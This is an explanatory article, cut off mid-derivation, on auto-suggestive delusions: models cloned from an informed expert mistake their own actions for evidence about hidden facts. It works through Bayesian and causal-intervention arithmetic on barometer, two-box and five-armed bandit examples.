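# Auto-suggestive delusions: when a sequence model treats its own actions as evidence

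## Predicting an expert and acting in the expert's place

An auto-suggestive delusion, or self-delusion, is an error that can arise when a model trained to predict someone's behaviour begins to choose the actions itself. Suppose a stock trader with good private information buys just before prices rise and sells just before they fall. A model trained on the trader's records will correctly treat a purchase as evidence that the price is about to rise, because the trader was acting on that information. If the model then places the orders itself and still treats each purchase this way, it will predict a rise after every purchase it makes, even without the trader's information. The usual remedy is to treat the model's own actions as outside interventions, which have effects but are not evidence about what was already the case.

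In the machine-learning term "auto-suggestive delusion", "delusion" means a badly wrong probability. A model can have one without having beliefs in any richer sense. The term is unrelated to the delusions that some chatbot users develop.

### Sequence models

A sequence model is a probability distribution over the next item in a sequence, given the items so far. The items can be words, the pixels of an image, or the alternating actions and observations of a driver on a road. In symbols the model supplies P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), where the bar means "given". Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities together gives the probability of a whole sequence:

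P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

This product does not require the items to be independent, as Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Machine Learning*, so the same method works for images as well as language.

One can use such a model in two ways. In prediction, each real item arrives from outside, and the model forecasts the next one. In generation, a program draws the next item at random from the model's distribution. If the model gives "tea" 70 percent and "coffee" 30 percent, the program draws "tea" about seven times in ten. It then adds the drawn word to the past and repeats the procedure. From the second step on, part of the past is the model's output, but P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) is written the same way whether x₂ and x₃ came from the model or from outside.

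*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), the DeepMind report that gave the present account of self-delusion, notes that the method is optimal on average for prediction under the standard score, which penalizes a model more the less probability it gave to what happened. Problems arise only when the model generates its own actions.

### Hidden facts and Bayes' rule

A latent variable, usually written θ, is a fact that affects the data but does not appear in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) gives an example from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. When the air pressure in a region drops, the mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm comes. If a notebook recorded whether the barometer fell and whether there was a storm each day, but never the pressure, the pressure would be the latent variable.

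Bayes' rule turns an observation x into a revised probability for the hidden fact:

P(θ | x) = P(x | θ) × P(θ) / P(x)

Suppose the pressure is low on 20 percent of days, and the barometer falls on 90 percent of those days and, wrongly, on 10 percent of the others. It falls on 26 percent of all days (18 percent with low pressure, 8 percent without), so when it falls, the probability of low pressure is 18/26, or about 69 percent. This revised probability is the posterior. If storms follow on 70 percent of low-pressure days and 5 percent of the others, the chance of a storm is 50 percent on a day when the barometer falls, compared with 18 percent on an average day.

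A sequence model trained on the notebook's records would arrive at the same 50 and 18 percent, without anyone telling it that air pressure exists. It behaves as if it inferred the hidden fact and then averaged over what remained uncertain. Ortega and colleagues make the general point that when latent variables govern a sequence, predicting the next item from the past amounts to Bayesian prediction. So a model can learn the link between an action and a hidden fact even if its designers have never thought of it.

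### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph is a drawing in which each variable is a point and each arrow runs from a cause to something it directly influences. The barometer's graph has two arrows:

barometer ← air pressure → storm

The barometer and the storm are correlated even though no arrow joins them. Air pressure is a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate beyond any effect that one has on the other.

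Now suppose someone opens the barometer and forces the mercury down by hand. The chance of a storm stays at 18 percent. The hand has taken over from the air pressure as the cause of the reading, and the graph loses an arrow:

hand → barometer      air pressure → storm

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), an intervention sets a variable through a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves every other causal link unchanged. The entry describes this as "breaking the arrows" that point into the variable. In a randomised drug trial, for example, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, so education and health insurance no longer influence who takes it.

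The do-operator, a notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, distinguishes intervening on a variable from observing it. P(storm | barometer falls) is the probability of a storm on days when the barometer happened to fall, which is 50 percent. P(storm | do(barometer falls)) is the probability of a storm if someone makes the barometer fall, which is 18 percent. Revising a probability after observing an event is called conditioning.

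There is a simple rule for the calculation. Write the probability of everything as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes, then strike out the factor of the variable that someone has set. For the barometer the full product is

P(pressure) × P(barometer | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

and forcing the mercury removes the middle factor. With it goes the only term through which the reading could have borne on the pressure.

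The rule needs the right graph, and the records alone do not supply it. Take a different graph, in which the barometer controls the weather:

barometer → air pressure → storm

With suitable numbers, this graph produces the same long-run frequencies in the notebook. But in such a world, forcing the mercury down would bring low pressure, and the chance of a storm would go to 50 percent. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) makes the general point that two causal models can share one probability distribution and still predict different effects from an intervention. People know which graph is right because they know how barometers work or have tried pushing one, but a model fitted only to the notebook has no such knowledge.

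### Copying an expert from recordings

Behavioral cloning is the most direct way to turn a predictor into an agent. Engineers record an expert's situations and actions, train a model to predict each action from what came before, and then let the model act on its own predictions. This training is called off-policy because the model learns from histories that someone else produced (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). In on-policy training, the learner produces the histories itself. A cloned model never acts during training, but once in use it has to predict from histories that include its own actions.

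This change of histories causes several kinds of failure, of which self-delusion is only one. The best known is drift. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) trained a form of behavioral cloning to steer simulated robots through mazes, giving it only variables that were safe to rely on. An ant-like robot reached 88.9 percent of the expert's success rate in a medium maze of about 300 steps and 71.2 percent in a large maze of about 700. A humanoid robot reached 30.8 percent on a task of more than 1,000 steps, though this comparison changes the robot as well as the length. In the large maze, the ant-like robot follows the expert's route at first, but small errors add up and take it to places that no recording covers, where its predictions are unreliable.

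The same experiments show another failure, which does involve a hidden variable. The expert could see which way the robot faced, while the copy had only a compass. Wind disturbed the compass and also pushed the robot about, so compass readings correlated with the expert's turns during training without causing them. A copy that relied on the compass might learn to turn right whenever the compass pointed east, and would then steer into walls once the wind changed. Methods that ignored the hidden variables had success rates near zero. Ortega and colleagues distinguish this kind of problem, where the misleading evidence is something the model observes, from self-delusion, where it is the model's own earlier action.

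To isolate that problem, suppose that prediction is perfect. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, do this with the stock trader. Their trader can tell whether a price is about to rise or fall, and always profits. The records hold only two kinds of story, "buy, then profit" and "sell, then profit", in equal numbers, and both begin from what looks like the same situation. The best possible predictor of these records gives buying and selling 50 percent each, and expects a profit after either. Put in the trader's place, it buys or sells at random and loses money half the time. One can draw the cause with three arrows:

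θ → action      θ → outcome      action → outcome

Here θ is the coming price movement. It confounds the trader's action and the outcome, as air pressure confounds the barometer and the storm, except that the trader's action also affects the outcome. When the predictor trades, θ no longer influences the action, but the predictor learned its probabilities from cases where it did.

The mismatch between learning and acting also matters for planners. The paper *Do-JEPA* (2026) points out that a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, learns from logs what happened next, while a planner needs to predict what would happen if it took one action instead of another. These predictions can differ when a hidden cause influences both the logged actions and the scene, and the model's prediction error does not reveal the difference.

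### Can the predictor replace the expert?

Can a model that predicts an informed expert perfectly stand in for the expert by following its own predictions? If so, as Ortega and colleagues point out, one could build very general agents from recordings of people doing many tasks, without resource-intensive training by reward. The predictor of the expert's next action, P(next action | past actions, past observations), could also be used unchanged as the rule for acting.

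Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun raised the underlying problem in two papers published in 2010, after preprints in 2008 and 2009. They were working on adaptive control, where a designer has a good controller for each possible environment but does not know which environment the machine will face. The natural plan is to mix the controllers, weight each by the probability that its environment is the real one, and update the weights by Bayes' rule after every event. In *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*, Ortega and Braun (2009) found that this plan works for a machine that only watches but fails for one that acts, because the machine's own actions then count as evidence about the environment.

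They explained the trouble with a story about a statistician. She observes a number x₁ from some source and updates her probabilities for the source's hidden parameter θ. Next she draws a simulated number x₂ from her own model. She would never update on x₂, which only reflects what she already thinks. But then she learns that the source is waiting for her x₂ and will produce a further number x₃ that depends on it. Now x₂ has to enter the calculation somehow. Ordinary conditioning gives

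P(θ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ) × P(x₂ | x₁, θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second factor on the right is the mistake, because it rewards whichever values of θ would have made her own simulated number likely. Treating x₂ as an intervention strikes it out:

P(θ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃) ∝ P(x₃ | x₁, x₂, θ) × P(x₁ | θ) × P(θ)

Her number still appears in the first factor because she can learn from how the source responded to x₂. She can't learn from the fact that x₂ came up. Ortega and Braun used this to derive the Bayesian control rule, a method of acting that updates only on observations. They also wrote that inference from one's own actions leads to paradoxes, and cited the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice.

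The 2021 report applied the argument to large sequence models, which by then could write fluent text and were increasingly used for other tasks. It uses "delusions" in its title and "self-delusion" and "auto-suggestive delusions" in its text. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) calls the same problem "causal delusion". Ortega and colleagues credit the papers by Ortega and Braun with first describing the problem, while Douglas and colleagues add that Zhang and others described it for imitation learning in 2020.

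Their answer was no, unless special conditions hold. It is enough, for example, that the model sees everything that affects what happens next and what the expert chooses, and that the expert's rule for choosing stays the same over time. The trader's copy fails the first condition. Douglas and colleagues stress that a larger model or more records of the same kind would not help, because the copy already predicted the trader perfectly.

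The harm this does depends on how much the observations reveal about θ. If the records had included the trader's private data, and the copy also had access to that data, the action would provide no further evidence about θ, and conditioning and intervening would give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues think that many practical domains are close enough to this case for the effect to be negligible. The harm is greatest when observations are sparse or ambiguous and the model must act before it can get more information.

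## Two boxes and one prize: how acting on a prediction creates a false belief

The simplest example of the error is a guessing game that Ortega and colleagues call the prize-or-frog problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. Someone tells an expert where the prize is, and the expert opens that box. An observer who does not know where the prize is notes which box the expert opened and what was inside. After many rounds, an engineer trains a model on these notes. The model then has to choose a box in the expert's place.

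### The joint distribution

Let θ be the box that holds the prize, a the box that someone opens, and o what comes out of it. The location influences the expert's choice, and the location and the choice together determine what comes out, so the causal graph has the same three arrows as the stock trader's. The probability of a whole round is the product

P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ) is 1/2 for each box. P(a | θ) is the expert's rule, which is 1 for the box with the prize and 0 for the other. P(o | θ, a) gives the rules of the game, in which the right box always yields the prize and the wrong box always yields the frog.

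| Prize is in | Box opened | What comes out | Chance of this location | Chance that the expert opens this box | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

All other combinations, such as a frog coming out of the box with the prize, break the rules and have probability 0. The notes leave out the location, so half of them read "box 1, prize" and the other half "box 2, prize". Someone reading only the notes would not know there was a frog.

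### Predicting and acting, with the location seen or hidden

If the model can see where the prize is, it does well in either role. As a predictor, it correctly forecasts which box the expert will open and what will come out. When it chooses the box itself, it follows the expert's rule, opens the box with the prize, and correctly forecasts the prize.

Now hide the location and let the model predict the expert. Before the expert moves, the model averages over the two locations:

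P(a = 1) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

Suppose the expert opens box 1. Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1/2) = 1

and so the forecast of a prize is

P(prize | a = 1) = 1 × P(θ = 1 | a = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2 | a = 1) = 1

This is correct. The expert knew where the prize was, so the expert's choice gives the location away.

Now suppose the location stays hidden and the model chooses the box. It gives each box probability 1/2, so the program draws one at random, say box 1. The model then predicts what will come out. Its input is "box 1", the same as before, so it again predicts the prize with probability 1. It would have done the same for box 2. But half of the boxes drawn this way hold the frog.

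| | The expert chooses | The model chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Location seen | Forecast 1, true rate 1 | Forecast 1, true rate 1 |
| Location hidden | Forecast 1, true rate 1 | Forecast 1, true rate 1/2 |

### The factor that the intervention drops

To correct the forecast, ask how probable the model's choice of box 1 was for each location of the prize. The model did not know the location and drew its box at random, so the probability was 1/2 either way. Putting that number where the expert's rule stood gives

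P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The result would be the same if the model had a habit of choosing box 1 and did so 80 percent of the time, because 0.8 would then appear in every term and cancel. It only matters that the chance of the choice did not depend on where the prize was. The forecast becomes

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × P(θ = 1) + 0 × P(θ = 2) = 1/2

This is a case of the back-door adjustment formula, which averages the outcome over the hidden fact, using the probabilities the fact had before the action.

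Once the box is open, the agent has an outcome to learn from as well. These are the probabilities of the location given the choice and the outcome, with the choice treated as evidence and then as an intervention:

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

They differ only in P(a | θ), the kind of factor the statistician had to remove. Kaddour and colleagues retell the game in their survey and also trace the delusion to this factor. In the two-box game, it is 1 for the box the model drew and 0 for the other, so it rules out one location before anyone has looked inside.

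Engineers who build controllers with more traditional methods rarely have this problem. Ortega and colleagues explain that in control theory and reinforcement learning, the action is usually a label that selects a distribution of outcomes. It has no probability in the model, so there is no factor P(a | θ) to include by mistake. A sequence model assigns probabilities to both actions and observations, so it does contain this factor.

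Ordinary conditioning also gives the right answer if the records show who chose. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, Pearl (2013) adds an extra cause to the graph for each variable that someone might set. This cause is either "idle", meaning that the variable follows its usual causes, or equal to the setting that someone has imposed. In the box game, this adds a column to the notes. The chance of a prize is 1 given "box 1, idle" and 1/2 given "box 1, set from outside". The model has no such column and treats every round as idle. The brain appears to have something similar. Whitford and Ford (2026) explain in *A primer on corollary discharges* that signals derived from a person's motor commands go to sensory areas and help to separate the sensations the person causes from those the world causes.

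### An expert who is right nine times in ten

The perfect expert makes the arithmetic easy but is not essential. Suppose the expert has a good but fallible tip and opens the right box 90 percent of the time, wherever the prize is. The four possible rounds now have these probabilities:

| Prize is in | Box opened | What comes out | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | Box 1 | Prize | 0.45 |
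| Box 1 | Box 2 | Frog | 0.05 |
| Box 2 | Box 1 | Frog | 0.05 |
| Box 2 | Box 2 | Prize | 0.45 |

Conditioning on box 1 keeps the two rounds in which someone opened it and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The prize is then in box 1 with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. Intervening gives 0.5, as before.

A probability tree makes the difference between conditioning and intervening easier to see. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath et al., 2020) represents a random process as a tree that branches at each step. Here the tree branches on the location, then the choice, then the outcome. Conditioning on choosing box 1 means deleting every path where the choice is box 2 and rescaling all the remaining paths together. The deletion removes 0.05 of the probability from the half of the tree where the prize is in box 1 and 0.45 from the other half,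 so the location probabilities shift from 50–50 to 90–10. Intervening means giving box 1 all the probability at each point where the choice is made. This rescales only the branches at those points, so the location probabilities stay at 50–50.

If an expert is right with probability q, the model's forecast is q but the true rate is 1/2. An expert who guesses therefore causes no delusion, and the error in the model's forecast grows as the expert becomes better informed.

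### What it costs

When an agent makes only one choice, the delusion makes its forecast wrong but its action no worse. A deluded agent conditions on its own choice, while a correct agent treats the choice as an intervention. If both are trained on the perfect expert, neither knows where the prize is when it chooses, so both pick at random and get the prize half the time.

The two agents act differently at the next decision. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the frog nothing. Each agent has chosen a box but not opened it, and a buyer who knows no more than they do offers 7 for it. The deluded agent values the box at 10 and refuses, while the correct agent values it at 5 and sells. Over many rounds the deluded agent averages 5 and the correct one gets 7. Copying the expert who is right 90 percent of the time wouldn't help, because the deluded agent would then value the box at 9 and still refuse.

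The delusion also makes information look worthless. Suppose that, instead of receiving an offer for the box, the agents can pay 2 to learn where the prize is and then switch boxes. The correct agent pays, because doing so raises its expected return from 5 to 10 − 2 = 8. The deluded agent already expects 10, so it doesn't pay, keeps its box and averages 5. Failing to seek information does much more damage when the same choice is repeated.

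### When the frog appears

Half the time, the deluded agent opens its box and finds a frog. If it learned from the perfect expert, it had given this event probability 0, so the posterior is undefined. Suppose it opened box 1. For θ = 1, the product is 1/2 × 1 × 0, since the prize box never yields a frog. For θ = 2, it is 1/2 × 0 × 1, since the expert would never have opened box 1. Both products are 0, so dividing each by their sum, as Bayes' rule requires, gives 0/0.

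When an event in a probability tree has probability 0, someone has to choose the probabilities after it. Genewein and colleagues use a uniform distribution, while noting that many choices are possible. A uniform distribution over the two locations would leave the agent at 50–50, but a frog in box 1 proves that the prize is in box 2. The correct agent's formula gives this answer, because the products are 1/2 × 0 for box 1 and 1/2 × 1 for box 2.

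A trained network would usually give the frog some tiny probability instead of exactly 0, so it would avoid the division by zero. This is not much of an improvement, because the notes contained no frogs, and so the training data do not determine what the network predicts after seeing one. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) points out that when a model learns to predict an environment's responses, even a perfect training score fixes its predictions only for situations that occur in training.

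An agent that learned from the 90 percent expert recovers more easily. It had given the frog a 10 percent probability, and once the frog appears, both formulas put the prize in the other box with certainty. But its forecasts are still less accurate on average. Under the standard score, the loss for an event that had probability p is the base-2 logarithm of 1/p. This agent loses about 1.74 bits per round on average, compared with 1 bit for the correct agent.

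The deluded agent takes longer to recover when the evidence is weaker than an open box. Suppose the agent listens before opening, and hears a croak 80 percent of the time if the frog is in its box and 20 percent of the time if it is in the other. A croak is then four times as likely if the agent has chosen wrongly. The correct agent starts at 50–50, and after one croak it gives the prize a 20 percent chance of being in its box. The deluded agent that copied the 90 percent expert starts at odds of 9 to 1 in its own favour. After one croak the odds are 9 to 4, because it treated its own random draw as stronger evidence than the croak. It still gives its box a 69 percent chance, and would turn down an offer of 6 for a box worth 2. Its odds fall below even, to 9 to 16, only after a second, independent croak. If it had copied the perfect expert, it would be certain of its choice, and no number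 of croaks would change that.

### When seeing and doing agree

Causal graphs show when conditioning on one's own action is harmless. Pearl showed that once the direct causes of a variable are known, every forecast is the same whether someone set the variable or it took its value naturally. In the box game, the prize's location is the only direct cause of the expert's choice, so the two forecasts agree for an agent that sees the location. They would also agree for a copy of the trader that had the private data.

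The agreement can also hold when the causes of the action remain hidden. Suppose the expert knows nothing about the boxes and opens box 1 whenever it rains. A model that conditions on its own choice of box 1 will infer rain, for no good reason. Its forecast for the box will still be the correct 1/2, because rain has no influence on where the prize is. *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012) gives the general form of the rule: seeing and doing agree when there is no back-door path from the action to the outcome. A back-door path is a connection that leaves the action through one of its causes, such as

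choice ← location → outcome

Seeing the location blocks this path. The path does not exist in the rain example, because rain affects only the choice. So a model can be deluded about one thing and still forecast another correctly.

In Suwandi's analysis, the agent also follows the same rule for choosing whatever the hidden task is. P(a | θ) is then the same for every θ and cancels, so conditioning on the action leaves the probabilities of the task unchanged. An engineer could meet this condition by having people open boxes at random and training the model on those rounds. The model would correctly forecast a probability of 1/2 for either box, but it would have no expertise to copy. Suwandi warns that logged data may fail the condition when the demonstrator used information that is missing from the record, and that information is what makes an expert worth imitating. There are also many intermediate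 cases. For example, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* treats hidden variables that the expert knows only in part and that change during a task.

Partial information about the location shrinks the problem but does not remove it. Suppose the notes and the model's input both include a label for each round that names the prize box correctly 95 percent of the time. The expert still knows the true location. The model learns that the expert opens the labelled box 95 percent of the time, and it does the same. It wins when it follows a correct label or ignores a wrong one, which happens in 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 percent, of rounds, but it always forecasts a 100 percent chance of winning. The gap is about 10 points, compared with 50 points without a label. A label that is right 99 percent of the time reduces the gap to about 2 points.

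But the average hides a large error in the one round in twenty when the model draws the box without the label. In that round it predicts the prize with certainty, although the prize has a 5 percent chance of being there.

### Which came first, the choice or the prize

All of this assumes that the prize is in its box before anyone chooses. Change the story so that a stagehand waits behind the table. Someone points at a box, and the stagehand slips the prize into it and the frog into the other. The notes from this game would again read "box 1, prize" half the time and "box 2, prize" the other half, and even a full record with the location would have the same joint distribution. But the choice now causes the location, so the product has different factors:

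P(θ, a, o) = P(a) × P(θ | a) × P(o | θ, a)

Intervening on the choice removes P(a) and leaves P(θ | a), which is 1 for the chosen box. The probability of a prize, given that the model set the choice, is therefore 1. The inference that was a delusion before is correct in this game, and the model is right to refuse 7 for the box. The choice is now the first branching in the tree, so intervening on it can affect everything else, which lies below it.

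Because of this reversal, which Ortega and colleagues also point out, "never learn anything from your own action" would be a bad rule. An agent should take its action's effects into account, so it needs to know what they are. As with the barometer, it can't learn this from the records alone. Someone who knows nothing about the boxes could find out by choosing at random a few times. A single frog would rule out the stagehand. If the prize were in place beforehand, only about one in a thousand runs of ten choices would find the prize every time.

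## A five-armed bandit: why a wrong guess keeps confirming itself

The agents in the two-box game chose only once. When the same choice repeats, a deluded agent's first draw can decide all the later ones. The simplest setting for this is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A player faces a machine with several arms, each of which pays out with its own fixed probability. The player doesn't know these probabilities and wants as many payouts as possible over many rounds. The arm that has done best so far seems the most likely to pay out now, but pulling another arm may reveal that it is better.

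Ortega and colleagues built a bandit with five arms and an expert to copy. One arm, chosen uniformly at random before the game starts, is the best throughout. This arm, θ, is hidden from the learner. It pays out with probability 0.75, and every other arm with probability 0.25. The expert knows which arm is best but makes mistakes, pulling it with probability 0.6 and each of the other four with probability 0.1. The learner's model includes all these probabilities, but the learner sees only which arms it has pulled and which pulls paid out. It has to play twenty rounds in the expert's place.

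In each round the learner gives every arm some probability of being the best, and it mixes the expert's five possible ways of playing in those proportions. If it gives arm 3 the probability b, it pulls arm 3 with probability

0.6 × b + 0.1 × (1 − b) = 0.1 + 0.5 × b

At the start, b is 0.2 for every arm, so it pulls each arm with probability 0.2.

### One pull without a payout

Suppose the learner pulls arm 3 in the first round and gets nothing. If it conditions on its own pull, as it would on the expert's, each arm's new weight is its old probability times the chance of the pull times the chance of no payout:

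arm 3: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030

each other arm: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015

The five weights add up to 0.090, so the probability that arm 3 is the best rises from 0.20 to 0.030/0.090, or 0.33. The probability that the learner pulls arm 3 again also rises, from 0.20 to 0.27, even though the arm has just failed.

If the learner treats the pull as an intervention, the middle factor drops out:

arm 3: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

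each other arm: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15

These add up to 0.65, and the probability for arm 3 falls to 0.08.

A pull of arm 3 by the expert multiplies that arm's odds against any one other arm by 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies the odds by 0.75/0.25 = 3, and a blank divides them by 3. A learner that conditions on its own pulls applies the factor of 6 to those too, so it multiplies an arm's odds by 18 after a payout and by 2 even after a blank. If it pulled arm 3 five times running and got nothing each time, its probability for arm 3 would go from 20 percent to 33, 50, 67, 80 and then 89 percent. A learner that intervenes uses only the payouts and blanks, so an arm's weight is 3 raised to the power of its payouts minus its blanks.

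### Six runs of twenty rounds

Ortega and colleagues print three sample runs for each kind of learner. They labelled the arms so that arm 1 is always the best.

| Learner | Arms pulled, rounds 1 to 20 | Pulls of the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on its pulls | 34333 33333 33333 33333 | 0 |
| Conditions on its pulls | 21212 11111 11111 11111 | 17 |
| Conditions on its pulls | 55222 25241 22222 22225 | 1 |
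| Intervenes | 14431 11531 11411 11111 | 14 |
| Intervenes | 54534 53323 11155 11111 | 8 |
| Intervenes | 21115 45414 51111 14111 | 12 |

Two of the three learners that conditioned on their pulls settled on a wrong arm, and the third settled on the right one after alternating between two arms for five rounds. The three learners that intervened tried more arms early on, and by the end they all pulled arm 1 almost every time. Six runs are too few to estimate how often each kind of learner fails, but they show how differently the two kinds play.

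In the first run, the learner pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five payouts, about the rate of a bad arm. Keeping score gives odds of 3 to the power 5 − 14 for arm 3 over arm 1, or about 20,000 to 1 against arm 3. Conditioning on the pulls multiplies those odds by 6 for each one, which makes them 31 billion to 1 in favour of arm 3.

The second figure is wrong only because no expert pulled the arms. If one had, then either arm 3 is the best and has had a run of bad luck, or arm 1 is the best and the expert has made the same mistake nineteen times. A run of bad luck would be much more likely.

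### Why the error lasts

Whether the payouts eventually correct the mistake depends on how much real evidence they add each round, compared with how much the model takes from its own actions. Logarithms of odds are convenient here because evidence adds up on that scale. Natural logarithms measure evidence in nats, and one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

Take a learner that is nearly sure of a wrong arm, and follow its odds for that arm against the best one. It pulls its wrong favourite 60 percent of the time, and each such pull adds ln 6, or 1.79 nats. It pulls the best arm by chance 10 percent of the time, and each of those pulls takes 1.79 nats away. On average its own pulls add

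(0.6 − 0.1) × ln 6 = 0.90 nats per round

in favour of the wrong arm. The payouts work in the other direction. Whenever the learner pulls either of the two arms, the result points to the truth three times in four and away from it once in four, so on average it removes 0.5 × ln 3 nats. The learner pulls one of them in 70 percent of rounds, and the payouts remove

0.7 × 0.5 × ln 3 = 0.38 nats per round

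On net, the wrong arm gains about 0.51 nats per round. The other arms don't change this, because evidence against the learner's favourite grows even more slowly when the comparison is with another bad arm.

A learner with this belief therefore tends to become surer of it. Its confidence still falls at times, so some learners escape while the wrong belief's lead is small. But escape becomes less likely with every round, and a learner has a positive probability of never escaping.

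The pulls do not favour the wrong arm this strongly from the start. Suppose the learner has narrowed the choice to two arms, a wrong one and the best one. At even odds it pulls both equally often, so the pulls cancel out as evidence on average, and the payouts move its belief towards the best arm. Once the learner gives the wrong arm a probability above about 71 percent, the pulls outweigh the payouts and its belief moves towards the wrong arm on average. A single pull can be enough to pass that threshold. If the first pull lands on a wrong arm and pays out, the learner gives that arm 82 percent, and one game in five begins this way (0.8 × 0.25).

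If the learner treats its actions as interventions, the 0.90 drops out, leaving only the 0.38 nats per round. Even if it somehow came to favor a wrong arm at odds of 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats, it would return to even odds after about 18 rounds on average.

The expert gets a payout in 55 percent of rounds. A learner stuck on a wrong arm gets one in 30 percent, less than the 35 percent it would get by pulling arms at random. It also never corrects its forecast of the expert's 55 percent, because it gives each missed payout less weight as evidence than the pull that produced it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small language-model agents similarly repeat a tool call that has just failed, though mainly because they tend to copy text already in the context.

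### When a wrong belief sustains itself

The same calculation works for other numbers. Let p be the probability that the expert pulls the best arm and q the probability for each other arm, with p larger than q. Let e be the probability that the feedback on a pull is wrong, with e below 1/2. In Ortega and colleagues' game p is 0.6, q is 0.1 and e is 0.25. A wrong belief sustains itself when what the pulls add exceeds what the feedback removes:

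(p − q) × ln(p/q) > (p + q) × (1 − 2e) × ln((1 − e)/e)

This looks complicated but simplifies. Divide both sides by p + q. Each side is then the same function, (2x − 1) × ln(x/(1 − x)), with x = p/(p + q) on the left and x = 1 − e on the right. The function increases as x goes from 1/2 to 1, so the left side is larger exactly when

p/q > (1 − e)/e

The left side is the factor by which one pull multiplies an arm's odds of being the best, and the right side is the factor by which a missing payout divides them. In the five-armed game these are 6 and 3. If the best arm paid out 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, they would be 6 and 9. A pull that paid nothing would then lower the arm's odds even for a learner that treats its pulls as evidence, and no wrong belief would last.

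For five arms, the condition sets how unreliable the feedback has to be before a copy can get stuck:

| Expert pulls the best arm | One pull multiplies its odds by | A wrong belief can last if feedback is wrong more often than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 396 | 0.25% |
| 90% | 36 | 2.7% |
| 80% | 16 | 5.9% |
| 60% | 6 | 14.3% |
| 40% | 2.7 | 27.3% |
| 20% (guessing) | 1 | never |

A learner gets stuck on a wrong guess more easily when it copies a better expert. It treats its own pulls as if the expert had made them, and a better expert's pulls are stronger evidence of which arm is best. If the expert is right 99 percent of the time, the learner can get stuck even when the feedback is also right 99 percent of the time.

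### Two thousand rounds

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same kind of bandit for much longer and across a range of settings. Their expert pulls the correct arm with a fixed probability and otherwise picks another at random. After each pull the learner sees a plus or a minus, which is wrong with some probability. They used five arms and 2,000 rounds, averaged the results over 100 trials, and checked whether the learner ended up making clearly more mistakes than the expert.

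The bandit experiment compares two learners. Both compute their Bayesian updates exactly, so neither has any training error. The off-policy learner updates as though the expert had made all the pulls so far, as a model would if it had learned only from the expert's records. The on-policy learner updates as though it had made the pulls itself.

The on-policy learner matched the expert except when the feedback was wrong exactly half the time, which makes the problem unsolvable because the feedback then contains no information about the arms. The off-policy learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others. Swamy and colleagues call the sharp boundary between these settings a phase transition, because a slight change in the expert's error rate or in the feedback could turn long-run success into failure.

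The inequality explains why the boundary is sharp. On one side, the average trend works against every wrong belief, so every learner eventually escapes, though escapes take longer closer to the boundary. Beyond it, the trend supports a wrong belief once it is strong enough, and some learners stay stuck however long they play. The boundary in their simulations need not lie exactly where the table puts it, because their learners also strayed from the chosen arm at random, at the expert's error rate.

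Swamy and colleagues also found that the off-policy learner coped with a wider range of feedback when the expert made more mistakes, as one would expect from the table. Their explanation is that such an expert plays more like someone pulling arms at random, so the expert and the learner produce more similar histories.

Where the off-policy learner failed, it kept pulling its first arm, which it had chosen at random. It was right in about one trial in five, even after 2,000 rounds of evidence that another arm was better. This is called latching, when an imitator repeats its own earlier action because it treats that action as the expert's. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier reports of latching in the steering, braking and accelerating of cars that learned from human drivers. It still occurs. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a cloned drone controller that mostly copied its own last command completed none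 of 60 missions.

### Who pulled the arm

Swamy and colleagues write down the two posteriors. With a₁, a₂ and so on for the pulls and o₁, o₂ and so on for the results, the off-policy posterior for the best arm is

P(θ) × P(a₁ | θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(a₂ | θ) × P(o₂ | θ, a₂) × …

and the on-policy posterior is

P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₂) × …

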